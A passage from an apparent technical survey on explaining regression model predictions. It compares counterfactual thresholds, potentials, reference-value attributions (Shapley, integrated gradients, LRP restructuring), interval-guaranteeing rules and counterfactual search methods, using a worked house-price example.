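where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted and λ is a tolerance that the user sets. Any input whose output falls outside the band counts as a counterfactual. The user can choose different tolerances above and below the prediction, or accept changes in one direction only.

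The definition suits an audit, where someone scores a model on thousands of cases and can't ask each person what they expected. A multiple of σ adapts to the scale of the data, so the same λ can be used for house prices and for days in hospital. The auditor learns how much a case would have to change before the prediction changed appreciably.

It is a poor substitute for the owner's question. With a two-sided band, as with the two-sided ε, a smaller house is as good a counterfactual as a larger one, so the program may tell an owner who hoped for 400 that 86 m² would have lowered the price to 298. The band's width is also unrelated to what matters to him, because it depends on σ, which measures how much prices vary across houses in general. If adding some mansions to the data raised σ from 80 to 120, the band would widen from 40 to 60 on each side, and the smallest qualifying change would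 grow from about 13 m² to about 20 m², even if the model still priced every house as before.

De and colleagues' example shows how little guidance λ gives. They take a house priced at 10,000 dollars, with a σ of 10 dollars and a λ of 100, so prices below 9,000 or above 11,000 count as different. But hardly any two houses would differ by 1,000 dollars in data with such a small spread. The example works only because multiplying an unhelpful σ by a large λ gives a plausible round number.

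### What sorting into classes loses

Another way to avoid choosing a target is to sort the outputs into bins and treat each bin as a class. Zhao and colleagues object that this doesn't address the search within a bin. With bins from 300 to 400 and from 400 to 500, an owner at 340 who would be content with 390 can't get a counterfactual for that increase of 50, because both prices are in the same bin. An owner at 399 can get one by adding a third of a square metre, even though the price rises by only 1.

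Even with a single boundary at exactly the right place, the class doesn't determine the amounts. Letzgus and colleagues showed this for factual explanations, using several functions that exceed 1,000 in the same cases. Counterfactuals have the same weakness. Suppose a second model takes the first model's price and compresses its distance from 400 by a factor of 60:

new price = 400 + (price − 400) / 60.

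Both models value the same houses at 400 or more, so the owner's nearest counterfactual is a floor area of 120 m² under either model. But the second model values his house at 399.0, so the extension would add 1,000 euros to that valuation, compared with 60,000 under the first model. An explanation that reports only that the valuation crosses the boundary doesn't distinguish the two models.

Reporting the output at the counterfactual restores some of this information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that methods commonly derive counterfactuals from class labels, even when a numerical score underlies the labels. It shows that the score makes counterfactuals informative if the function can change only at a limited rate. Suppose the owner learns that the model prices a certain larger house at 412, and that no model of this kind changes its price by more than 4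 per square metre. He can then infer that houses up to 3 m² smaller would also be priced at 400 or more. If he knew only that the larger house was priced above 400, its price might be 400.01, and he could infer almost nothing about slightly smaller houses.

### How a threshold can be brittle

Requiring a minimum change ε keeps the amounts, but Spooner and colleagues argue that the result can depend too heavily on ε. Their example has a single feature and a model whose output rises with it. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie above the original input q, and their outputs fall on either side of the larger of two thresholds:

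f(q) < f(q) + ε₁ < f(x₁) < f(q) + ε₂ < f(x₂).

With the threshold ε₁, the counterfactual is x₁. With ε₂, x₁ no longer qualifies and the counterfactual is x₂, which may be much further from q than x₁ even if the two thresholds are almost equal.

A linear model can't produce this effect, since raising ε by 1 only adds a third of a square metre to the extension. The fact that the output rises isn't enough either. There must also be a jump or a flat stretch in the model, or a limited list of inputs to choose from. Regression trees have both jumps and flat stretches. Suppose the company replaces its formula with a tree that prices houses like the owner's as follows:

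- under 115 m²: 340
- from 115 m² to under 160 m²: 395
- 160 m² or more: 405

If ε is 54, the prediction has to reach 394, and an extension of 15 m² is enough. If ε is 56, it has to reach 396, which takes an extension of 60 m². Raising the threshold by 2,000 euros therefore quadruples the size of the extension. Spooner and colleagues say the larger threshold is arguably worse in such a case, but add that nobody could have known this before running the search.

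Whether this is a defect depends on where the threshold came from. If a bank requires 400, 395 is not enough, and the owner needs to know that he would need 60 m² more for the model to predict 400. The jump then comes from the bank's rule and the model. If he only had a rough figure in mind, he would surely want to know that a 15 m² extension gets him to 395, but an explanation that uses a strict threshold leaves this option out.

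### Replacing the threshold with a curve

Spooner and colleagues' remedy is to give every output a score, which they call a potential, instead of dividing outputs into those that count and those that don't. They want the score to be low for outputs very close to the current prediction and also for outputs far beyond it. For a questioner interested in higher values, the score of an output y above f(q) is

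ρ(y) = z² · exp(−z²), with z = (y − f(q)) / w,

where w is a width that the user chooses. Outputs below the prediction score zero. There is a mirror image for people who want a lower number, and a symmetric version that adds the two.

The derivative shows where the score is highest:

dρ/dz = 2z · exp(−z²) − 2z³ · exp(−z²) = 2z(1 − z²) · exp(−z²).

This is positive between z = 0 and z = 1, zero at z = 1 and negative beyond it. The score therefore rises from zero at the current prediction to a peak of 1/e, about 0.37, at y = f(q) + w, and then falls again. With w = 60, the peak for the house is at 400:

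| Price | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 370 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 460 | 2 | 0.07 |

The score for 343 shows that the curve handles trivial changes well. One more square metre still counts as a change, but it scores so low that a search would never select it. The curve also suits a question about "roughly 400", but it misrepresents a question about a minimum. An owner who wants at least 400 would prefer 460 to 370, yet 460 scores less than half as much.

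Spooner and colleagues make the potential decrease beyond its peak to avoid counterfactuals that are too far from the original case. But the potential depends only on outputs, and a small difference in output can require a large difference in input. In the tree example with w = 60, a price of 395 scores 0.3627 and a price of 405 scores 0.3629. A search for the highest score would therefore choose the 60 m² extension over the 15 m² one, although their scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. With w = 59, the order is reversed and the search chooses 15 m². With this tree, the choice of counterfactual is sensitive to w under the potential, as it was to ε under the threshold.

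There are two ways to soften this. One is to penalise larger changes to the inputs, which the method allows. Even a very small penalty would favour the 15 m² extension. The other is to accept every output whose score is close to the best achievable. Spooner and colleagues define such near-optimal sets, and for the tree a margin of 1% would admit both 395 and 405. Under the original formula, a margin of 10% admits prices from about 387 to 414. But this is again an interval with sharp edges, and someone has to choose both the margin and w.

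Choosing w is therefore largely the same problem as choosing ε. The peak is at f(q) + w, so setting w to 60 sets the owner's target at 400. In their experiment on incomes, Spooner and colleagues chose w for each person so that the peak fell at a probability of 0.5, a target they had picked beforehand. However, the curve adds a ranking. A threshold of 400 discards the house at 395, while the potential gives it almost the same score as the one at 405. A program that displayed both houses would let the owner decide whether 10,000 euros was worth another 45 m².

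Choosing a target is easier when the problem already has a limit. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* finds counterfactuals less intuitive for regression and rates them only "moderate" for interpretability overall, but it makes an exception for some engineering problems, such as reliability analysis and systems that switch abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. Stress in a beam is continuous, but an engineer can ask what would bring it below the failure limit, which is as definite a target as approval is for a rejected loan applicant.

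### Several numbers at once

Some models return several numbers, and a foil for one of them doesn't specify the others. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, explain a neural network that docks a ship. The network uses eight measurements of the ship's position and motion to set five outputs: the force of one thruster at the front, and the force and angle of each of two at the back. They note that what counts as a "different enough" output depends on the context.

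When nobody specifies an alternative action, they look for a small change in the inputs that produces as large a change in the outputs as possible, subject to limits on both. The limits are essential. If the owner's house may vary only in area, and a search minimises the added area a minus the squared change in price, the quantity to minimise is

a − (3a)² = a − 9a².

Once a exceeds a small fraction of a square metre, this keeps falling as a grows, so the search always returns the largest house allowed. In the docking method, the search covers one region of inputs at a time, so it stops at the region's edges. Asking for the greatest possible difference removes the need to name a target, but the answer then depends on where somebody drew those edges.

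When a user asks why the network chose one action rather than another, Gjærum and colleagues look for a small change in the inputs that brings the outputs as close as possible to the requested action. They also prefer answers in which few outputs change. An operator who asks why the front thruster isn't pushing harder probably doesn't want an example in which both rear thrusters have also turned around.

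Measuring closeness across several outputs requires a common scale. Suppose the house model also predicted how many weeks a sale would take, and gave 340 thousand euros and 10 weeks. If the owner asks for 400 thousand euros and 8 weeks, a plain sum of squared differences gives a one-week difference the same weight as a difference of 1,000 euros, or of one euro if prices are entered in single euros. A target set avoids this by stating a condition for each output, such as at least 400 thousand euros and at most 8 weeks. However, there may be no input that meets both conditions, even if each can be met separately, because the changes that raise the price may also slow the sale.

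The problem is different again when the outputs come from separate models. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) considers groups of models that share many of their inputs, and observes that existing methods explain one outcome at a time. For example, a bank and an insurer might each have a model of the owner's house. An extension that raised the valuation to the bank's minimum would also change the insurer's premium, but a counterfactual for the bank's model alone wouldn't include that change.

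## Factual explanations relative to a reference value

With 400 as the reference value, a factual explanation has to divide the gap of −60 among the area, the bathroom and the location of the owner's house. The result is an attribution, which gives each feature a score, and the scores should add up to −60. This property is conservation, which some authors call completeness or efficiency. In a linear model the division takes one line of arithmetic, but the owner needs a second house as well as the figure of 400 to carry it out.

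### One house, three comparisons

Let wᵢ be the coefficient of feature i, xᵢ the feature's value for the house in question, and x̃ᵢ its value for the reference input. The attribution is

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each score is the difference between the two houses in one feature, multiplied by what a unit of that feature adds to the price. The constant of 60 cancels because it is in both prices, so the scores add up to the price difference. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls this the canonical definition for linear models, so there is no choice of method to argue about. There is still a choice of reference input:

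| Reference input | Price | Area | Bathrooms | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average home: 90 m², 1.5 bathrooms, 8 km | 328 | +30 | −10 | −8 | +12 |
| Friend's house: 110 m², 2 bathrooms, 7.5 km | 400 | −30 | −20 | −10 | −60 |
| Neighbour's house: 120 m², 1 bathroom, 10 km | 400 | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

The score for area changes sign between the first two rows because the house, at 100 m², is larger than the average home but smaller than the friend's. Its area raises the price relative to the average home and lowers it relative to the friend's. Software that compares his house with the average home will therefore present its floor area as an advantage, although he asked why its price fell short of 400.

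The last two rows have the same reference value, yet one attributes the difference to all three features and the other only to the area. A reference value therefore doesn't determine the attribution, just as it didn't determine the contrastive cause. One remedy is to average the attributions over several reference inputs. The average of these two rows is −45, −10 and −5, which also adds up to −60. Letzgus and colleagues say that averaging reduces the bias from a single choice, but doesn't remove it entirely and takes much more computation. The owner might also find the averaged scores harder to use, because they no longer describe a comparison with any particular house.

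There is usually no natural default for the reference value either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely contain a neutral case, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the scores. SHAP often uses a sample of background cases instead of one reference input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that different backgrounds define different target quantities, so two analysts with different samples may disagree without either making an error.

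### Three methods for models that aren't linear

In most models, the value of a square metre depends on the other features. Letzgus and colleagues give a simple example, an auction in which the item sells for the highest bid. The two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, so the item sells for 1,100. How much of that price is due to each bidder?

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, solves this by adding the bidders one at a time, in every order, and averaging what each adds to the price. If the higher bidder arrives first, the price goes from 0 to 1,100 and the lower bidder then adds nothing. If the lower bidder arrives first, the price goes from 0 to 900 and the higher bidder then adds 200. The averages are 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower.

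Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. But the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each added feature. Letzgus and colleagues consider the exact calculation infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 features. However, there are fast exact algorithms for tree models, and sampling gives approximations for other models.

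Integrated gradients, a method for models with a computable slope, moves in small steps along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. At each step it multiplies the change in each feature by the model's slope for that feature, and it adds up the products for each feature. If both bids rise from zero in proportion, the higher bidder is ahead at every step, so the method assigns all 1,100 to that bidder and nothing to the lower bidder, to whom the Shapley value assigned 450. Both divisions are conservative and start from the same reference input. Letzgus and colleagues warn that integrated gradients may miss important parts of a model's behaviour because it examines only one line through the input space.

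Sarpong and Commey attribute such disagreements to different assumptions rather than mistakes. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Another assumption is what it means for a feature to be absent. A method can replace the feature's value with the reference input's, which may produce an unrealistic house, or average the predictions over realistic houses that share the remaining features. The two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent, so they differ for dependent features such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

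Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works only on models with a layered structure, mainly neural networks. It starts with the prediction and passes it back one layer at a time. A neuron j receives a share Rⱼ of the score Rₖ of each neuron k above it, in proportion to its contribution zⱼₖ to that neuron:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) Rₖ.

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it is practical for images with thousands of inputs. The scores add up to the prediction if the network has no biases (the constants added at each neuron) or if the rule leaves them out.

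LRP doesn't require the user to supply a reference input. But its common forms imply an input of all zeros as the reference, according to Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. Engineers often standardise features before training, so that zero stands for the average. For a network trained on standardised house data, LRP would then implicitly compare the owner's house with an average home, whatever comparison he had asked for.

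### Explaining the gap in the prediction's own unit

To build the user's question into the explanation, Letzgus and colleagues define a new function to explain, in which ỹ is the reference value:

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ.

They insist on conservation because it keeps the scores in the prediction's own unit. They concede that rescaling can make any set of scores conservative, but the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed. They also advise against transforming the predicted quantity without converting it back. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price, for instance, the contributions add up to a logarithm rather than an amount of money.

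If the reference value is the seller's base price of 1,000, the amount to explain is her benefit of 100. The lower bidder wouldn't have paid even the base price, so his share of this benefit should be 0 and the higher bidder's should be 100. Rescaling the earlier Shapley values from a total of 1,100 to 100 would wrongly give the lower bidder 41 and the higher bidder 59.

Subtracting 1,000 from the output doesn't solve the problem either. Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on differences between outputs, so the constant cancels. With both reference bids at zero, the Shapley values are still 650 and 450, which total 1,100 rather than 100. The calculation has to start from a pair of bids at which the price is 1,000, and there are many such pairs. If both reference bids are 1,000, the shares are 100 and 0. If the higher bidder's reference bid is 0 and the lower bidder's is 1,000,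 the shares are 150 and −50.

Clipping avoids the search for a new reference input. One explains

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ),

which is zero at the original reference input as long as the output there is below ỹ. In the auction, the price exceeds 1,000 only once the higher bidder has arrived, so he adds 100 in either order and the shares are 100 and 0.

Letzgus and colleagues caution that clipping can introduce a bias of its own, though a smaller one, as the house example shows. Suppose a buyer asks why the price is 340 rather than 310, and the reference input has zero for every feature, for which the model predicts a price of 60. Without clipping, the Shapley values are +300 for floor area, +20 for the bathroom and −40 for distance. With clipping, they are +40, +10 and −20. These add up to 30 as required, but the bathroom receives only half of the 20 that the formula assigns to it. In half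 of the orders in which the features can be added, the bathroom is added before the floor area, when the price is far below 310 and the clipped function stays at zero.

Clipping in this form also fails to answer the owner's question, because 340 − 400 is negative and so the clipped function is zero for his house. He would have to use min(0, f(x) − 400) and start from a house worth 400 or more.

### Changing the network instead

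LRP needs a different solution because subtracting ỹ only changes the bias of the last layer. LRP doesn't explain biases, so its scores stay the same and the −1,000 is left unexplained beside them. Letzgus and colleagues propose two deeper changes to the network.

The simpler one is retraining. They fit a second network ĝ to the shifted function by minimising

Σₙ (ĝ(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²

over the training cases for which g(xₙ) lies in a chosen band around the reference value. They keep the last bias fixed, since otherwise training could just shift it by ỹ and leave the explanation unchanged. The new network may reach the same outputs by different means, however. With too little data it may pick up accidental cues that the original didn't use, or it may lose bad habits that an auditor would have wanted to discover. Every new reference value also requires another round of training.

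The alternative, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without training. It requires a final linear layer on top of a layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the auction, such a network can compute the higher bid as

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂)⁺ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁺ + ½(x₂ − x₁)⁺,

where ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. With bids of 1,100 and 900, the three neurons have the values 2,000, 200 and 0. The neuron for the sum supplies 1,000 of the price, and the neuron for the difference supplies only 100. The seller's question is about the difference, but the sum dominates the explanation.

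The first step turns the reference value into a set of reference activations, one per neuron, that would produce an output of 1,000. Many sets would work, and Letzgus and colleagues choose one by a procedure they call flooding. They subtract the same amount t from every activation, set negative results to zero, and adjust t until the output is 1,000. Here t is 100, and the reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. These include most of the coarse effect but only half of the fine one, which leaves 100, 100 and 0 to be explained. Each of the two active neurons therefore now accounts for 50 of the seller's 100.

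After this step, each neuron outputs ρ(z) − ã, where ρ is the ReLU function, z the neuron's input and ã its reference activation. LRP has no rule for a neuron of this kind, so the second step replaces it with three ordinary ones:

ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(−z + ã).

With ã = 100, an input of 200 gives 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, and an input of 50 gives 0 + 0 − 50 = −50. The last hidden layer is now three times as large, but the network computes exactly f(x) − ỹ.

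For the auction, one can trace the scores back to the bidders by hand. The version of LRP that Letzgus and colleagues used in their tests gives extra weight to positive connections. With their setting for the lower layer and no biases, the restructured network assigns about 93 to the higher bidder and 7 to the lower. The original network assigns them 62 and 38 when its scores are rescaled to total 100. Restructuring therefore brings the scores much closer to the ideal answer, though not all the way.

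### How well the changes work

Letzgus and colleagues compared these approaches on five datasets with 4 to 13 features, few enough to compute Shapley values. The datasets included an artificial auction with eight bidders, the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and 506 housing values from Boston. They measured each approach's squared error against clipped Shapley values and divided it by the error of random attributions with the correct total. A score of 1 therefore means no better than chance.

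On average, the error of restructuring was more than 22% lower than that of rescaled LRP scores, and the error of retraining was 17% lower. Restructuring's advantage ranged from about 15% on the auction data to 34% on a synthetic dataset, while retraining's was only 3% on the Boston data. A cruder correction, which subtracts an equal share of the reference value from every feature, could be far worse than chance. Its error reached 23 on the auction data at the highest reference value.

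These are real improvements, but restructuring still had errors between 0.12 and 0.61, so it only partly reproduced the Shapley values. The standard is debatable because of how clipping affects the bathroom. Using this standard also limited the test to reference values between zero and the prediction, so the results don't cover people who, like the owner, expected a value higher than the prediction.

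Letzgus and colleagues did use higher reference values with a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. They restructured the network and explained its predictions relative to 10, 40 and 80 years. For a 96-year-old, all parts of the face contributed when the reference was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes when it was 80. For a 50-year-old compared with 40, no part of the face had a strong score, which suggests that the model detected nothing unusual for that age. In a photograph of a baby, a hat began to count towards greater age as the reference value rose, possibly because it resembled white hair. For reference values above the prediction, they had to modify the flooding step to treat neurons with positive and negative output weights differently.

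The heatmaps are plausible, but they also depend on the LRP rule used in the layers that process the image. Letzgus and colleagues chose a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Higgs and colleagues object to this rule for regression because opposing influences are often physically meaningful there. They tested it on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. This rule had a correlation of only 0.68 with a simple method of the same family, compared with 0.95 for the other LRP rules they tried.

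For the molecule demonstration, Letzgus and colleagues retrained SchNet, a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. With the original reference value of zero, the explanations attributed most of the energy to the atoms, and the bonds were hard to tell apart. The new reference was based on the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds. With this reference, double bonds and rings stood out, as a chemist would expect. When the researchers stretched one carbon-oxygen bond, only the retrained network's heatmap clearly showed where the molecule had changed.

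But the two networks also predicted different energy changes for the stretched molecule, 1.45 electronvolts for the original and 2.46 for the retrained one, although both were about equally accurate on ordinary molecules. The heatmaps may therefore differ partly because the networks learned different functions. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee a physically sensible explanation. For the Lorenz system, Higgs and colleagues calculated reference explanations directly from the equations, and the network's explanations sometimes differed most from these where its forecasts were best.

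### One explanation for each range of outputs

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, later found a way to prepare for many reference values at once. They split the output y into ranges of width τ, each with a component they call a range expert:

zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

With ranges of 100, the house's price of 340 splits into 100 + 100 + 100 + 40. Explaining why it is 340 rather than 300 requires attributing only the last 40. Other questions correspond to other weighted sums of the experts. Integrated gradients can be applied to the experts directly. LRP still requires training an additional part of the network to separate the experts, and, as with retraining, that part may rely on different features.

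In a model of wine ratings, integrated gradients ranked price as by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. When the explanation was split into ranges of the rating, price dominated only in the lowest range, which separates average wines from poor ones. It hardly mattered in the highest range, which separates excellent wines from good ones. In a network that estimates age from photographs, the mouth had a negative score for people with predicted ages above 77 when 77 was the reference value. To check this, the researchers covered parts of the photographs with an average, younger face. Covering the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but covering the mouth often raised it, in line with its negative score.

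Their wind turbine experiment is more convincing because the correct answer was known. They took real data from a two-megawatt turbine, added artificial losses to simulate the turbine not facing the wind properly, and asked how much output it had lost to each misalignment. Standard LRP systematically overestimated the losses, while the version with range experts was much closer on average. Like the owner's question, this one concerns a shortfall from an expected value.

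Across five benchmark datasets, the range experts made attributions more faithful by 2.5% to 51% with LRP and by 2% to 11% with integrated gradients. The faithfulness measure replaces features in order of their scores and records how quickly the output changes. Because the replacements came from real cases with the desired reference output, it tests the comparison that the user asked about. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), which compares attribution methods on about 50 datasets, including regression problems, used zeros for all replacements and left the effect of that choice to further research. But the XpertAI benchmark covered only cases in the top range of outputs, so it too tested reference values below the prediction.

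### Rules that guarantee an interval

A factual explanation can also be a rule, which lists conditions that the house meets and that together are enough to keep the prediction within a chosen interval.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, developed such rules for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. In their example, a model of three trees grants a loan of 2,000 dollars to a married, self-employed applicant who earns 2,200 a month. If the interval is 1,500 to 2,500, one condition is enough: an income above 2,000. If it is 1,750 to 2,250, there are two minimal rules:

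- income above 2,000, self-employed and married
- income above 2,000 but not above 3,000, and self-employed

Being self-employed with an income above 2,000 isn't sufficient, because an unmarried person who earned more than 3,000 would get 2,350. Each rule is minimal, meaning that dropping any condition breaks the guarantee, and the model gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

To find a rule, the algorithm starts with all the conditions that the case satisfies and tries to remove them one by one. It drops a condition only if the remaining ones still keep every possible prediction within the interval. Checking this exactly is computationally hard, so a quick, cautious check first removes as many conditions as it can, and an exact solver then tests the rest. The resulting rule can depend on the order of removal. A second algorithm computes the narrowest interval that a given rule guarantees,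 which is often narrower than the one the user requested.

The Python library PyXAI implements the method, but according to its documentation, *Explaining Regression*, only for boosted trees, and the user must set the interval. PyXAI produces what *Tree-Specific Explanations* describes as an easier kind of rule, by adding up the most extreme values that the individual trees could still output. Those values may not be possible together in any one case, so the rule may include unnecessary conditions, but its guarantee still holds.

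An attribution can't offer such a guarantee, but providing one can require a very long rule. For a model of house prices, Audemard and colleagues needed about 50 conditions on average to keep the prediction within 0.5% of the model's output range on either side, and 34 to keep it within 2.5%. A full description of a house had about 62 conditions. For a model of abalone, a kind of shellfish, two conditions were usually enough at either tolerance. Audemard and colleagues fairly attribute long rules to the model rather than the method, since a long rule shows that the prediction really depends on many features, but few homeowners would read a rule with 34 conditions.

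*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for neural networks that add up separate functions, each of one or a few features. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values keeps the output within a tolerance δ, whatever values the others take. Suppose homes have one to three bathrooms and lie up to 20 km from the centre. If only the distance varies, the house's price can rise or fall by up to 40. If only the number of bathrooms varies, the price can rise by up to 40, and if both vary, it can rise by up to 80. With a tolerance of 40, the area and the number of bathrooms form a sufficient set, and so do the area and the distance. With a smaller tolerance, all three features are needed.

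The owner wants to know why the price isn't 400 or more, so the appropriate interval is everything below 400. A narrow interval centred on 340 would also exclude prices such as 300, which he never asked about. The tree model from the discussion of thresholds prices houses like his at 340 below 115 m², at 395 from 115 to 160 m², and at 405 above 160 m². For an interval from 330 to 350, the rule is "under 115 m²", while for everything below 400 it is "under 160 m²", which is more general and answers his question.

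Even with the right interval, a rule may include features that the house shares with the one its owner is comparing it with. Under the original formula, 100 m² and a single bathroom are enough to keep the price below 400, but the neighbour's house, at 400, also has one bathroom.

A sufficient rule also doesn't determine the prices of houses that fall outside it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) distinguishes input regions that are sufficient for a given range of outputs from those that are also necessary for it. For the tree, "under 160 m²" is both sufficient and necessary for a price below 400, since all larger houses are priced at 405. "Under 115 m²" also guarantees a price below 400 but isn't necessary for it. If the owner relied on that rule and extended his house to 120 m², the tree would still price it at only 395.

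## Searching for inputs that would give the other number

A counterfactual search looks for a house close to the owner's that the model would price at 400. A rule that keeps the price below 400 doesn't identify such a house. Finding one takes a few lines of algebra for a linear model. For other models, a program has to try out inputs, and what it can find depends on how much access it has to the model.

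### A penalty for missing and a penalty for moving

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a single minimisation. If x is the actual input, x′ the changed one, y* the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs, they look for the x′ with the smallest value of

λ(f(x′) − y*)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and λ is its weight. The formal definition maximizes over λ for each x′, so any input that misses the target has an infinite penalty, and the solution is the nearest input that hits the target exactly. A fixed λ would make the target a soft constraint. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of λ, then increase λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target.

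For a linear model and squared distance, there is an exact solution. Let w be the list of coefficients, δ = x′ − x the change and g = y* − f(x) the gap, which is 60 for the house. The objective becomes

λ(w·δ − g)² + ‖δ‖².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

δ = λ(g − w·δ)w,

so each feature changes in proportion to its coefficient. Taking the product of both sides with w and solving for the part of the gap that remains gives

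g − w·δ = g / (1 + λ‖w‖²).

For the house, ‖w‖² = 3² + 20² + 4² = 425. With λ = 0.01, the search returns a house priced at 388.6, which is 60/5.25 = 11.4 short of 400. With λ = 1, the price is 0.14 short, or 140 euros. No finite λ gives exactly 400, but as λ grows, the change approaches δ = gw/‖w‖², the smallest change that does.

If d is instead the sum of absolute changes, the shortfall is 1/(2λc) regardless of the size of the gap, where c is the largest coefficient in absolute value. A gap smaller than this produces no change. If only the area may vary and λ is 0.01, the shortfall is again 16.7, so if the owner asked for 350 instead of 400, the search would return his house unchanged.

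### What counts as near

Which house at exactly 400 is nearest depends on how much a square metre counts relative to a bathroom or a kilometre in the distance measure. The table gives the solution for four distance measures. The scaled versions divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, which here is 30 m², 0.5 bathrooms and 5 km.

| Distance | Area | Bathrooms | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
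| Squared, raw units | +0.4 m² | +2.8 | 0.6 km nearer |
| Squared, scaled | +18.8 m² | +0.03 | 0.7 km nearer |
| Absolute, raw units | none | +3 | none |
| Absolute, scaled | +20 m² | none | none |

In raw units, adding a bathroom counts as the same size of change as adding one square metre, but it raises the price almost seven times as much, so the answer consists almost entirely of bathrooms. This result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the database recorded area in hundreds of square metres, minimising unscaled squared distance would give a change of 19.9 m² and hardly any change to the bathrooms, although the model and the house would be the same.

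After scaling, one unit of area adds 90 to the prediction, one unit of bathrooms adds 10 and one unit of location adds 20. Minimizing absolute distance changes only the feature with the largest effect per unit, which here is area. Minimizing squared distance changes all three, because very small changes add very little to the total when squared. Few people would want an explanation that includes a change of 0.03 of a bathroom, so absolute distance usually gives the more readable answer.

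Wachter and colleagues met the same problem in a regression task. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0, the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual raised the grade average to an absurd 8.4 and the exam score only to 20.6. Another student's counterfactual lowered the grade average to −1.6. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, so in raw units a change of several grade points counted as small. After rescaling, the first student's counterfactual was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

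As a first choice, they recommend dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. A few mansions in the data affect this measure less than they affect the standard deviation. But if more than half of the houses have one bathroom, the median absolute deviation for bathrooms is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

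The law school search also returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The fix was to run the search once for each permitted value and keep the closer result. Doing the same for the number of bathrooms gives exactly three more with raw squared distance, and an extra 19.1 m² and a location 0.7 km nearer with the scaled version. Separate runs are practical for one such feature, but ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 runs.

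Other features need limits. If only the location may change, the formula moves the house 15 km towards the centre, which is only 10 km away, and so returns a distance of −5 km. If the distance can't go below zero, the closest prediction to the target is 380.

### Following the slope

A neural network has no such formula, but a program can calculate how a slight change in each input would affect the objective. Gradient descent moves all the inputs a little in the direction that lowers the objective, recalculates and repeats. This works like training, except that the inputs change while the weights stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, and found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well.

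The method can stop at a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists further away. To reduce this risk, researchers usually start from several random inputs and keep the best result. On images, the method tends to produce changes too small for people to see, so image methods often use a generative model in the search.

Gradient descent also fails on trees. The tree from the earlier examples prices every house under 115 m² at 340, so the slope at 100 m² is zero. Only the distance penalty still affects the search, and it keeps the search at the starting point.

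Some optimisers need only the model's outputs. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* used one of them, Nelder–Mead, on tree-based models. Nelder–Mead evaluates the objective at a small group of inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst one. Run from 20 starting points in a simulated problem with two features, it found an answer with a squared error of only 0.012. This still does not guarantee that the answer is the nearest one.

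### Starting from real cases

WhatIf returns the most similar case on record whose prediction lies in the target set, so it needs no optimisation. The R package that Dandl and colleagues describe measures similarity by Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the feature's range in the data, counts a differing category as 1, and averages over the features. For the owner, WhatIf would probably return the neighbour's house, which differs from his only in being 20 m² larger.

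If the neighbour's house isn't in the data, the nearest match may differ from the owner's house in every feature. NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) reduces these differences by copying features from the match one at a time. Suppose the match is the colleague's house, which has 120 m², two bathrooms, a location 15 km out and a price of 400. Copying only the area into the owner's house gives 400, only the bathrooms gives 360, and only the location gives 320. The area is enough, so NICE stops there and leaves the owner's bathrooms and location unchanged.

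If the match had been the friend's house, which has 110 m² and two bathrooms and is 7.5 km out, the same steps would have given 370, then 390, and finally 400. NICE would have had to copy all three features, so it would have ended with the friend's house itself.

To choose which feature to copy next, the regression version calculates how much closer copying each one would bring the prediction to the target interval. It divides this progress by the number of changed features, the distance from the original input or the distance from real data, whichever the user chooses.

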